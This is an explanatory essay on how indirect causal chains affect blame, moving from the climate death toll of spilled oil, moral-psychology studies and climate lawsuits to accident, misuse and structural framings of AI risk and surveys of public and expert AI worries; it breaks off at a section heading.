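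*The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler, 2021) estimates how many deaths each additional tonne of CO2 causes. Bressler added deaths from heat and cold to DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate, and ran it with and without a little more CO2 emitted in 2020. If the world warms by 4.1°C by 2100, an additional 4,434 tonnes causes one death by then. If governments cut emissions enough to hold warming to 2.4°C, it takes 9,318 tonnes. The table applies both figures to the court's estimate of the spill and to the amounts the two sides argued for.

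| Estimate of oil spilled | CO2 if burned | Deaths by 2100, 4.1°C of warming | Deaths by 2100, 2.4°C of warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP: 2.45 million barrels | 1.05 million tonnes | 238 | 113 |
| Court: 3.19 million barrels | 1.37 million tonnes | 309 | 147 |
| US government: 4.19 million barrels | 1.80 million tonnes | 406 | 193 |

The choice of climate scenario affects the death estimate more than the dispute over barrels does. Warming of 4.1°C now looks pessimistic. The United Nations Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C, so the lower column is probably more accurate. Even in that column, the court's figure gives about 13 times as many deaths as the fire on the rig caused.

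These deaths would come late. In the warmer scenario, each additional million tonnes causes about five deaths between 2046 and 2050, and 40 between 2096 and 2100. Most of the victims are now children or have not yet been born.

### How far to trust the number

The range around Bressler's central estimate is wide. For the court's figure and 4.1°C of warming, it runs from about 235 fewer deaths than if nobody had burned the oil to about 930 more. The low estimate is negative because, according to some studies, warming will prevent more deaths from cold than it causes from heat. Bressler reviewed 100 studies and found only three broad enough to use.

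His model also counts only deaths from temperature, not those from floods, hunger, infectious disease or war, and it stops in 2100, when much of the CO2 will still be in the air. These omissions probably make the estimate too low. Recent evidence also suggests that it is too low. Bressler's model projects about 100,000 deaths a year worldwide while warming is below 2°C, only about three times as many as Barnes and colleagues attributed to warming in European cities in the summer of 2026 alone. The comparison is loose because his total subtracts the winter deaths that warming prevents.

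The rate also applies only to a small addition to global emissions. At 4,434 tonnes per death, the 38.2 billion tonnes that fossil fuels will emit this year would cause 8.6 million deaths by 2100. Ten years at that level would account for all 83 million deaths Bressler projects. Deaths rise faster than temperature in his model, so an added tonne does more damage than the average tonne, and multiplying his rate by all the world's emissions would count many deaths several times over.

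Selling an extra barrel of oil also raises the amount burned by less than a barrel, because the added supply lowers the price a little and other producers respond by pumping less. Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus estimated in 2014 that each additional barrel from a new pipeline would raise world consumption by 0.59 barrels. On that assumption, the toll falls from 309 to about 180 in the warmer scenario, and from 147 to about 90 in the cooler one. The spilled oil also did some damage to the climate, because clean-up crews burned about 5% of the well's oil on the sea surface and bacteria turned part of the rest into CO2.

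One or two hundred deaths is therefore a reasonable central guess, though a court could not identify the people who died. There is a small chance that the true effect is close to zero or even beneficial.

### A spilled barrel and a burned barrel

The public reaction to the spill was partly justified. Deaths are a poor measure of an oil spill's damage, and in money terms a spilled barrel does far more harm than a burned one. Bressler's model estimates the total damage from a tonne of CO2 at $258 in the warmer scenario, or $111 a barrel. BP's $20.8 billion settlement came to about $6,500 a barrel. Part of the settlement was punishment, and Bressler's figure uses a global average value for each life and gives less weight to later deaths. But even 310 deaths valued at $10 million each, roughly the figure American agencies use, come to less than $1,000 a barrel.

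People are therefore right to worry more about a barrel of oil spilled in the sea than about a barrel burned as fuel, but they can easily overlook how much oil is burned. The world uses about 100 million barrels a day, so every 45 minutes it uses about as much oil as the entire Deepwater Horizon spill released.

### Why indirect harm attracts less blame

Moral judgement also contributes to the difference in reaction. People blame BP for the spill because its staff did something wrong and harm followed, but engines that burn petrol are working as their makers intended. Psychologists have tested how blame changes when people cause harm less directly.

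Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, compared harmful acts with equally harmful failures to act. In one story, a tennis player named John wants his opponent to fall ill before a match and plans to recommend a salad dressing that contains an ingredient the opponent is allergic to. In one ending John recommends it, and in another the opponent orders it before John can speak, and John says nothing. Ten of 33 participants judged John's conduct worse when he recommended the dressing, none judged it worse when he kept quiet, and most thought the two equally bad. The participants who excused omissions also tended to say that an omission did not cause the outcome.

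Burning petrol is an act, however, so a bias in favour of omissions cannot explain why people excuse it. Edward Royzman and Jonathan Baron argued in *The preference for indirect harm* (2002) that part of this bias is a preference for indirect harm. In one of their cases, a stray missile is heading for a large airliner. An officer can move a small plane into its path, or tell the airliner to turn, in which case the missile will hit a small plane behind it. The deaths are the same, but participants tended to prefer the second option, where the small plane's destruction is a by-product of saving the airliner. Climate harm is also a by-product of driving.

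Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser (2006) asked whether people know that they follow such rules. Participants in an online test judged pairs of stories that differed in one respect, and then explained their judgements. They tended to judge harm more severely when it came from acting rather than not acting, involved physical contact, or was a means to an end rather than a side effect. About 80% could give an adequate reason when the stories differed in whether someone acted, about 60% when they differed in physical contact, and only about 30% when they differed in whether the harm was a means or a side effect. A person may therefore excuse a harmful side effect without being able to say why, which makes the habit hard to correct by argument.

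People can judge a company less harshly for causing harm through an intermediary, even when the harm is larger. Neeru Paharia and colleagues (2009) told people about a drug company that sold a cancer drug for $3 a pill. In one version, the company raised the price to $9. In another, it sold the rights to a smaller company, which raised the price to $15. People who read only one version thought worse of the company that raised the price itself, although its patients paid less. People who read both versions thought worse of the company that sold the rights. Few people compare an oil spill with burning the same oil. This experiment suggests that the comparison might change their view, though nobody seems to have tested it with oil.

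In the most recent of these studies, *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, 90 people considered a case in which Adam instructs Ben to attack a woman, Ben carries out the attack, and she dies. On average, participants gave Ben 58% of the responsibility for causing the death and Adam 42%. They divided blame and punishment more evenly, with about 54% going to Ben. American and British law, by contrast, generally treats the person who orders a killing as at least as culpable as the person who does it.

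In another experiment, with 256 people, the researchers added a step to the causal chain. In one story, the woman survived the attack with a damaged leg, which later caused her to fall downstairs and die. In this version, participants saw both men as somewhat less of a cause of her death and less deserving of punishment, but did not reliably blame them less. The added step accounted for only about 2% of the variation in judgements of cause, after allowing for the other factors, while the difference between the two men's roles accounted for 31%.

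Intentions mattered more than distance. When Adam only wanted Ben to rough the woman up, 76% of participants gave Ben the maximum score as a cause of her death, and 33% gave Adam the maximum. When Adam wanted her dead, the two men's scores did not reliably differ. About a quarter of the participants misremembered who had intended what, which probably made the results less clear.

These experiments suggest that the number of steps between an oil well and a heatwave may reduce blame less than the fact that no one along the way wants the harm. They also suggest that people would probably judge an oil company more harshly if they thought it had known what its fuel would do and had misled its customers. The experiments don't match the oil company's case exactly, because an oil company doesn't instruct its customers to do anything and the study's stories all had an identified victim.

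### Natural causes and weak moral triggers

Whether people see harm as a moral issue depends on what they think caused it. Gisela Böhm and Hans-Rüdiger Pfister distinguish fear and sadness, which people feel about the consequences of environmental risks, from the moral emotions of anger and guilt, which they feel about somebody's wrongdoing. In their experiments, human causes provoked more of these moral emotions than natural causes did. Michael Siegrist and Bernadette Sütterlin (2014) found that human causes can also make the consequences seem worse. Their participants rated the death of the same number of birds in an oil spill more negatively if people had caused the spill than if nature had.

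Climate harm has human causes, but its victims experience it as weather. The fifth of Americans who think natural patterns cause most of the warming have no more reason to be angry about a heatwave than about an earthquake.

*Climate change and moral judgement* (2012), a review by Ezra Markowitz and Azim Shariff, drew such findings together and gave six reasons why climate change is a weak trigger for moral judgement. The problem is abstract and complex, and nobody intends it. People resist messages that make them feel guilty, and uncertainty lets them hope for the best. Political groups disagree about which moral values are at stake, and the victims seem far away in place and time. The review contains no experiment comparing the importance of the six reasons. Evidence for the last one, psychological distance, has since proved inconsistent.

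Naming other culprits can also weaken people's sense of responsibility. *Multilevel causal attributions on transboundary risk* (2023) reports two randomised experiments on air pollution, with about 300 participants each. People who learned of causes in other countries held their own country less responsible, and this predicted less support for controls on domestic industry. But people who held foreign countries more responsible gave more support to policies aimed abroad two weeks later. Almost every country can truthfully say that most of the emissions causing climate change came from elsewhere.

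### Does one driver do any harm?

Individuals can say the same, and philosophers disagree about whether they are right. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong imagined driving a car that uses a lot of petrol on a sunny Sunday, just for fun. He accepted that global warming is a grave harm and that governments must act, but he argued that the drive does not cause the harm. The drive is not necessary for the harm, because warming will happen without it, and it is not sufficient, because warming would not happen if this were the only drive. He compared the drive with pouring a quart of water into a river that is about to flood a town downstream. He also considered other moral principles and concluded that none makes the drive wrong. In his view, a person's real duty is to press governments for better policies.

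John Nolt (2011) responded to the claim that one person's emissions are negligible by estimating their effect. He multiplied the average American's share of the world's emissions over several decades, about one part in two billion, by the number of people whom warming might seriously harm over the next thousand years, perhaps four billion, which gives about two people. He called the estimate crude and concluded that the average American is responsible for the serious suffering or death of one or two people.

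Bressler's comparable figure is lower, at 0.29 deaths for an average American's lifetime emissions of 1,276 tonnes, or about half that in the cooler scenario. He counts only deaths caused by temperature until 2100. His figure estimates the effect of adding all those tonnes in 2020. State of the Planet, Columbia University's climate news site, points out that this does not mean each living American is on course to kill 0.29 people.

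Sinnott-Armstrong could accept both numbers, because a lifetime of emissions is much more than one drive's, and an average share of the total harm does not show that any particular drive made a difference. Defenders of individual responsibility answer with expected harm, the measure that risk analysts use. If the Sunday drive uses ten litres of petrol, it emits 23 kilograms of CO2, and at Bressler's higher rate about 190,000 such drives cause one death. If harm comes in sudden steps, so that most drives do nothing and an occasional one triggers a step, each drive has about a 1 in 190,000 chance of causing a death. If harm builds up smoothly, each drive causes a tiny part of it. The expected harm is the same either way.

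If each death takes away 20 years of life, that drive takes an expected 55 minutes of life from other people, or about 26 minutes in the cooler scenario. Avram Hiller made a similar argument in 2011 and judged a Sunday drive to be morally equivalent to ruining someone's afternoon.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Ewan Kingston replied in 2018 that climate harms emerge from enormous totals, and that nothing in climate science shows that a single drive makes any storm or heatwave worse. They are right that nobody could detect such an effect. But warming rises in near proportion to total emissions, and scientists know of no amount too small to add to it, which supports the argument from expected harm as far as temperature. The step from temperature to harm depends on averages. The remaining disagreement is about what it means to harm someone. Sinnott-Armstrong looks for a victim who would have been better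 off without the drive, while his critics think adding to a stranger's risk is enough.

On the view that adding to risk is enough, drivers have a reason to cut their own emissions or pay for the damage, whatever other people do. Neither view implies that understanding the causal chain will make drivers feel guilty, and a person can find Sinnott-Armstrong's argument convincing without misunderstanding the climate.

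### Tracing damage to companies

A court has an easier task with a company than with a driver because the company's share of emissions is so much larger. The usual legal test of causation is whether the injury would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, tried to apply this test to 111 fossil fuel producers. They ran the following calculation for each of the largest ones:

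1. They took the company's past emissions from a public database, including those from customers who burned its products.
2. They ran a simple climate model more than 1,000 times with all the world's emissions, then again without the company's CO2 and methane. The difference was the company's share of warming, which for Chevron came to about 0.025°C in 2020.
3. They used results from larger climate models to convert this into hotter extremes in each region, measured by the five hottest days of the year.
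4. They applied a statistical relationship between extreme heat and economic growth. In the tropics, each additional degree on the hottest days lowers growth by more than one percentage point, while in temperate regions the effect is modest.

By this calculation, heat that Chevron's emissions caused cost the world economy $1.98 trillion between 1991 and 2020, with a 90% range of $0.79 trillion to $3.57 trillion. For all 111 companies, the loss was $28 trillion. Callahan and Mankin also attributed about $3 billion of losses in the French heatwave of 2003 to Chevron, with a range from almost nothing to $7 billion. For the Russian heatwave of 2010, the range was from a gain of $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion. The evidence is much stronger for a company's effect over decades than for its part in any one disaster, although many lawsuits concern one disaster.

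The calculation covers less than a court might consider. It removes Chevron's emissions but holds the rest of the oil trade constant, whereas without Chevron other producers would have sold some of the same oil. It also leaves out the benefits of the energy, which Callahan and Mankin acknowledge were immense. The result depends on when responsibility begins. For a company with 5% of global emissions, losses are $4.2 trillion counting from 1850, $3.3 trillion from 1977, when Exxon's scientists first successfully projected warming, and $2.5 trillion from 1990. Callahan and Mankin leave the choice of start date to judges and juries.

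Including customers' emissions raises the same question as the story of Adam and Ben, because the company sells the fuel and somebody else burns it. Plaintiffs describe few steps between the sale and the harm. For example, a lawsuit by Multnomah County in Oregon, quoted in slides by Callahan and Mankin, calls a deadly heatwave in 2021 "a direct and foreseeable result" of the companies' decision to sell as much fuel as they could.

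### Climate damages in court

Setzer and Higham (2026) report in *Global Trends in Climate Litigation* that more than 3,600 climate cases have reached courts in 62 countries. Most do not seek damages from emitters, and none of the cases has yet led a court to order a company to pay damages for contributing to global warming. They also report that judges have become more willing to hear such claims in full, partly because plaintiffs now present better evidence for each link from emissions to harm.

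Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the German energy company RWE for about €17,000 toward protecting his town from a glacial lake, a share of the cost that matched RWE's share of historical emissions. A German court rejected the claim in May 2025, as Eco-Business' *Climate change in court* reports. The judges accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable for damage on another continent, so the length of the causal chain did not defeat the claim. It failed because the risk was too low, with an expert putting the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at only about 1%.

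American cases have mostly been about whether state courts may hear them. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018, and the Supreme Court heard the companies' appeal on 5 October 2026. *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026) describes their argument that the Constitution and the Clean Air Act bar state lawsuits over global emissions. Several justices doubted the constitutional part. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson said the companies' principle seemed very close to a test of causation, which a state court could settle by examining the facts.

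Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell, told the justices that the case was about deception, not emissions. The distinction may help the city legally, and it also fits what psychologists have found about blame. Selling a lawful product for its intended use doesn't look like an accident or a crime, but a company hiding what it knew does. Tobacco and opioid makers have paid billions of dollars on similar grounds. Justice Brett Kavanaugh still saw a "wall of precedents" against state lawsuits over pollution from elsewhere.

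According to *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026), the ruling could decide whether more than two dozen similar claims go ahead. Ford (2026) called the outcome an open question after the hearing, in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*. The justices may also find that they cannot rule yet, because no Colorado court has reached a final judgment.

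Legislators disagree about whether fossil fuel companies should be liable for climate damage. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *What to Watch in Climate Litigation in 2026*, Vermont passed the first law to charge the companies for the costs of climate change, and the federal government has sued states to block such laws. A bill in Congress would also stop climate lawsuits against the companies, and New Zealand's government plans to shield companies from climate liability. If the Supreme Court sends Boulder's case back and Congress doesn't intervene, the city will still have to prove to a Colorado court that the companies' conduct caused its losses.

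## Artificial intelligence: accidents, misuse and structural harm

A court hearing a climate lawsuit has to look back from a flood or heatwave to a company that sold fuel decades earlier. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) also have to decide how far back to look. Many of them sort the risks into accidents, in which a system does something nobody intended, and misuse, in which someone uses a system to do harm. For example, a self-driving car failing to recognise a cyclist is an accident, and a criminal faking a relative's voice to get money is misuse.

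Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that the accident and misuse categories usually cover only the last step of a causal chain, the system that failed or the person who abused it. Remedies then tend to focus on the same step, as with ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for culprits. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a structural perspective, which covers risks that arise because a technology changes people's incentives and surroundings, even without malfunction or misuse. Warming from fossil fuels is an example.

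### Railways, submarines and a disabled brake

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's oldest example is the First World War. In 1914, European armies relied on railways to move millions of men, and the timetables interlocked so closely that governments felt they had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Germany had only one current plan, which sent most of its army west, although the crisis had begun in the Balkans. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, yet they may have helped turn a regional crisis into a general war. Historians still disagree about how much the timetables mattered, so the case is an illustration rather than strong evidence.

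The nuclear example is about the future. Nuclear deterrence requires each side to be able to strike back after an attack, often with missiles hidden in submarines. Better AI could help a country analyse sensor data and track those submarines. Its rival might then fear losing its weapons in a first strike, which would give it a reason to escalate first in a crisis. That fear could lead to war even if the tracking didn't work. The war itself might involve no AI, and an inquiry that began with the first missile would probably blame a president or a general. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this is.

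Their third example is a real accident from March 2018, when a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had turned the braking off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers worried that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit.

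The criminal case focused on the most immediate cause. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television programme. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Her inattention was a cause of the death, but punishing her did nothing about the competition that had led the engineers to disable the brake.

One way to tell whether a risk is structural is to ask whether it would remain if one person behaved differently. If a would-be bomber changes their mind, the danger from that bomber disappears. If one engineer refuses to cut corners while every company is racing to release a product, another engineer will probably do it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the snow. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong defends the Sunday driver on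 the same grounds, since the warming will happen with or without the drive.

### Is a known side effect an accident?

The three categories overlap, as the Uber crash shows. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, therefore treats structure as a way of looking at any risk. The post gives misinformation as another example. Someone who spreads it with a language model is misusing the model, but researchers may have released it because their careers depend on publishing. On this view it makes no sense to ask what percentage of AI risk is structural, though one can ask how much a particular risk would shrink if incentives changed.

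Some risks are neither accidents nor misuse. Companies and armies might hand more and more decisions to AI systems to avoid falling behind their rivals. People could lose control this way without anyone being malicious or incompetent.

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, criticizes dividing existential risks (x-risks) from AI, such as human extinction, into accidents and misuse. Krueger thinks most of these risks are structural, "like climate change". Krueger argues that "misuse" suggests a villain, though almost nobody wants to destroy the world, and that "accident" suggests nobody could have seen the harm coming, though "a known side-effect is not an accident", as Krueger put it in the discussion. Krueger thinks the harm is more likely to come from somewhat selfish people who accept a small risk to everyone for a large benefit to themselves.

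Several other researchers disagreed about the word "accident." Steven Byrnes pointed out that President Carter's commission on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant assigned plenty of blame. He also wanted a term for an AI that kills people against its makers' wishes, because newcomers tend to assume that any talk of AI catastrophe is about villains. Rohin Shah thought "structural," rather than "accident," was the word that excused people, since it implies that no particular person or company was at fault, whereas people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. Krueger agreed that this was a good point but replied that "accident" leads people to think developers only need to be more careful.

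They were arguing from their own sense of the word, and none of them had evidence of how the public understands it. The objection about blame is a serious one, because climate change has shown how easily each contributor can point to the others. A scale borrowed from law, which a commenter listed under the Effective Altruism Forum post, avoids some of the difficulty:

| Legal term | What the person knew | Possible example |
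|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wanted the harm | A criminal who uses AI for fraud |
| Oblique intent | Knew the harm would follow as a side effect | A company that sells a product it knows will injure some users |
| Recklessness | Knew there was a chance of harm | Engineers who disable a brake, knowing that a crash becomes more likely |
| Negligence | Should have known | A developer who skips a standard test |
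| Accident | Could not have been expected to know | A motorist in 1900 whose exhaust warms the planet |

The scale sorts people by what they knew, regardless of how many steps separate the act from the harm. The same act can therefore move up the scale as science advances. A motorist today knows far more about exhaust than one in 1900, although exhaust causes harm in the same way.

### First-order and second-order risks

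*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes AI risks in seven ways, one of which is the length of the causal chain. A second-order risk is an unintended consequence of another effect. For example, if AI causes mass unemployment, the unemployment is a first-order effect and any political collapse that follows is second-order. Chin adds that writers on AI risk often neglect second-order effects.

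Chin then classifies six catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The only one Chin classes as second-order is a race between countries to develop AI that raises tensions until an unrelated incident starts a war. Chin classes the carbon emissions of AI data centres as first-order.

Climate harm is clearly indirect if its physical steps count. The disagreement arises because Chin counts social consequences as new steps but treats the physical ones as a single effect. Since the number of steps depends on how they are counted, a finding that people overlook "second-order" harm would mean little unless the researchers explained their method of counting. Chin's distinction is still useful for choosing remedies, because cleaner electricity would reduce the emissions, while preventing a war over AI would mostly require diplomacy.

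### Which harms people name

More Americans were negative than positive about AI in all five surveys compared in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026). In the Pew Research Center survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. In a September poll of 2,140 adults, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say too fast (76% against 54%), but that gap is less than half as wide as the party gap over the cause of global warming.

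Job loss is one of people's main worries about AI. GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) compares two polls by Quinnipiac University. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, and the share who feared for their own job rose from 21% to 30%. Similarly, fewer people in climate surveys expect harm to themselves than to future generations. The gap in the job polls is not necessarily wishful thinking, because AI could eliminate one job in ten while most workers keep theirs.

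People can easily picture losing jobs to AI. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, describes driverless trucks running up and down the motorway day and night. A driver who pictures the truck that will replace them sees the cause and the victim together, but nobody has a similar image linking a litre of petrol to climate harm. Chin also classes unemployment as a first-order effect, so worry about jobs is weak evidence that people notice indirect harm.

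Electricity bills are better evidence of how people perceive indirect harm from AI. More AI requires more data centres, and their electricity use can raise prices for everyone connected to the grid. In a Politico poll, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% blackouts and 21% job loss, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. Quinnipiac found in March that 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community, with 72% citing electricity costs and 64% water use, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). The link between AI and higher bills has several steps, but people can see a large data centre nearby and a monthly bill, and local politicians and campaigners have explained the steps in between.

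People are also aware that AI may concentrate power. In a poll for *The Economist*, Americans expected AI to benefit high earners and technology giants and put low-paid workers at risk, according to TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*.

Polls can also miss structural harm because their questions leave it out. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, which 52% chose, or about autonomous AI agents doing harm, which 33% chose. These options are close to the categories of misuse and accident that Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticised. Neither option fit someone who feared a race between companies or a more nervous nuclear rival. None of these polls asked about such chains, so the results don't show whether the public has thought of them.

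### Extinction, and six per cent

In the same Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The figure was much lower in a poll that asked about likelihood. Of 3,008 registered voters polled in May and June, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, as Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. Only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters, and more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, expected extinction but did not rank AI that high.

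Extinction by AI would be catastrophic and beyond people's control, two qualities central to dread. Its low ranking therefore counts against the idea that people neglect climate change only because it is slow and undramatic. They can neglect dramatic threats too, perhaps because they doubt their vote would make a difference or because they have more immediate worries, such as rent. Some respondents may also answer "likely" without really expecting to die.

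Politics has begun to shape these answers. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, and the figures are now 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Features of the hazard cannot explain this difference, just as they cannot explain the party gap over global warming.

### How the public and the experts differ

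Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 1,100 Germans and 119 academic AI experts about 71 things that AI might do within ten years. Each person rated 15 of them on six-point scales, which the researchers converted to run from −100 to +100. These are some of the averages for how likely an outcome was and how risky it was for the participant personally:

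| In ten years, AI... | Likely: public | Likely: experts | Risky: public | Risky: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 | 42 | 31 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | −24 | 57 | 44 |
| drives cars independently | 69 | 60 | 36 | −11 |
| is misused by criminals | 68 | 91 | 68 | 78 |
| destroys many jobs | 46 | 57 | 49 | 46 |
| makes society lazy | 27 | −4 | 38 | 10 |
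| leads to personal loneliness | 26 | −22 | 40 | 18 |
| divides society | 42 | 44 | 47 | 58 |
| is influenced by an elite | 28 | 52 | 45 | 57 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 13 | 67 | 38 | 62 |

Across all 71 items, the experts saw less risk than the public (19 against 35) and more benefit (15 against −5). They also gave risk less weight in their overall judgements of AI, with benefit counting about three times as much as risk, compared with about twice as much for the public.

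The hypothesis about accidents predicts that the public will worry more about a car that might crash than about slow changes in society, but the Germans rated self-driving cars as less risky than lost jobs, loneliness or a divided society. This is not a fair test of the hypothesis, because "destroys many jobs" states a harm, while "drives cars independently" describes an ability and leaves participants to think of the crash themselves. Participants who read the harm in the question don't have to work out how it would come about.

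The gap between experts and the public gives the hypothesis some support. Experts thought it much more likely than the public did that AI would favour certain groups or serve an elite. Such harm is diffuse, and someone who loses a loan or a job to a biased system may never find out why. The public rated extinction and loss of control as much more likely than experts did. But the public also expected more loneliness and laziness, which doesn't fit the pattern because these harms are slow and diffuse. People may notice diffuse harm more readily when it resembles something in their own lives, such as a family looking at their phones at dinner.

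The expert figures are rough, because each expert rated only 15 statements and each statement was rated by only about 25 experts. Most of the experts worked in Germany. The risk ratings also seem to mix how bad an outcome would be with how likely it is, because the public rated extinction as less risky than misuse by criminals.

### Does catastrophe crowd out other worries?

Some critics fear that warnings about extinction from AI distract people from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions. This argument depends on worry being limited. Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer suggested in the early 1990s that people have a finite pool of worry, so more concern about one danger leaves less for others. Elke Weber applied the idea to climate change in 2006 and cited farmers in Argentina, who worried less about politics as they worried more about the climate, although the political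 risks had not changed.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a much larger test of whether a new threat reduces concern about climate change. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and June 2020 and found that their concern about climate change had hardly fallen. However, Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh found that people posted less about climate change on Twitter when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher. In a 2023 study, Matthew Sisco and colleagues concluded that attention is limited, but that worry about one threat does not reduce worry about another.

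Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments, 10,800 participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its present effects on society, or stressed its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. Overall, participants worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe.

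American opinion since then is at least consistent with this result, since fear of job losses and liberals' fear of extinction have both grown. But Hoes and Gilardi measured what people felt just after reading a few headlines. Their experiments could not show what happens when catastrophe dominates the news for months, or whether legislators who spend a session on extinction still have time to address biased loan decisions. Space on front pages and time in parliament are limited, so warnings of catastrophe could crowd out other harms there even if no reader worries less about those harms.

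## Experiments in making the climate link visible

Reading a handful of headlines raised people's concern about catastrophe from AI, at least during the experiment. Researchers have also tried short messages about climate change. Some explain how carbon dioxide warms the planet, some show slow warming as a series of yes-or-no events, and some tell people what caused a particular disaster. Others appeal to feelings, social norms or concern for future generations, without teaching anything about causes.

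These messages are hard to compare because researchers measured different outcomes. A person can learn how the greenhouse effect works without blaming people for warming, and can blame people without supporting a carbon tax or driving less. Most researchers also measured the outcome within minutes of the message.

### Teaching how the greenhouse effect works

Much of the Sun's energy arrives as visible light, which passes easily through the air and warms the ground. The ground gives off energy as infrared light, which human eyes cannot see. Carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases let visible light through but absorb infrared. When people add more of these gases, energy leaves the planet more slowly than it arrives, until the planet has warmed enough to restore the balance.

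In seven experiments reported in *Climate Change Conceptual Change*, Ranney and Clark (2016) tested whether learning the mechanism of global warming changes people's minds about it. The first five showed that virtually no Americans knew the mechanism. In four of those five, participants then received between two minutes (about enough to read 400 words) and 45 minutes of instruction. They understood the mechanism much better afterwards, and later tests in three of the experiments showed that the improvement lasted. Both liberals and conservatives also became more accepting of climate change.

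In the sixth experiment, participants who read only seven well-chosen statistics, with no explanation of the physics, also became more accepting of climate change. In the seventh, misleading statistics made people less accepting and much less confident in what they knew. Participants were evidently open to information whether or not it was accurate, so a rebuttal of the same length might undo the gain from a two-minute text.

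The gain among conservatives is surprising, because surveys show that better-educated Republicans are no more likely than others to blame human activity for warming. Both findings could be true if ordinary schooling rarely covers the mechanism, which seems likely, since almost nobody in the experiments knew it. But if both sides become more accepting, the gap between them may not narrow.

Other researchers have been more cautious about what explanations can do. Rotman, Weber and Perkins (2020) also studied explanations of the mechanism, and their paper, *Addressing Global Warming Denialism*, started by observing that the scientific consensus had brought little or no improvement in public opinion or behaviour. This is consistent with the experiments, since few people outside a classroom or laboratory ever read such an explanation. Taube (2023) pointed out that if explanations worked better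 for environmentalists, teaching them would leave everyone else behind. The gains among conservatives are some evidence against such a difference, although political leaning is only a rough guide to how much someone cares about the environment.

Knowing the causes of climate change may also do little to make people feel at risk. In *On the relationship between personal experience, affect and risk perception*, Van der Linden (2014) analysed a 2012 survey in which 808 people in the United Kingdom judged whether each of 13 things, such as burning fossil fuels, contributes to climate change. On average they got about six right. Their scores correlated very weakly with how dangerous they thought climate change was (0.09) and somewhat more strongly with how negatively they felt about it (0.22). Van der Linden's explanation is that climate change is a risk whether people or nature cause it, but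 a human cause provokes stronger feelings.

### Why an explanation can both persuade and weaken

Ranney and Clark's results seem to contradict the finding that intermediate steps weaken a perceived causal link, but many of their participants could doubt the link, unlike the people in the laboratory experiments. Accepting climate change is also mostly a judgment about whether a link exists, while the laboratory participants rated how strong it was.

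An example with invented numbers shows how both effects could occur in the same person. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that emissions warm the planet and would expect 2°C of warming if they do, for an average expectation of 1°C. An explanation of the mechanism then raises the 50% to 90%, but the additional steps make the process seem less reliable, so the person lowers the 2°C to 1.6°C. The average expectation still rises, to 1.44°C. Someone who was certain from the beginning would lower their expectation from 2°C to 1.6°C.

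The same text could therefore persuade doubters and slightly reassure people who were already convinced. Nobody appears to have tested this with climate change. In a direct test, all participants would learn how much warming each tonne of carbon dioxide causes, but only half would also get an explanation of the steps in between.

### A lake that stops freezing

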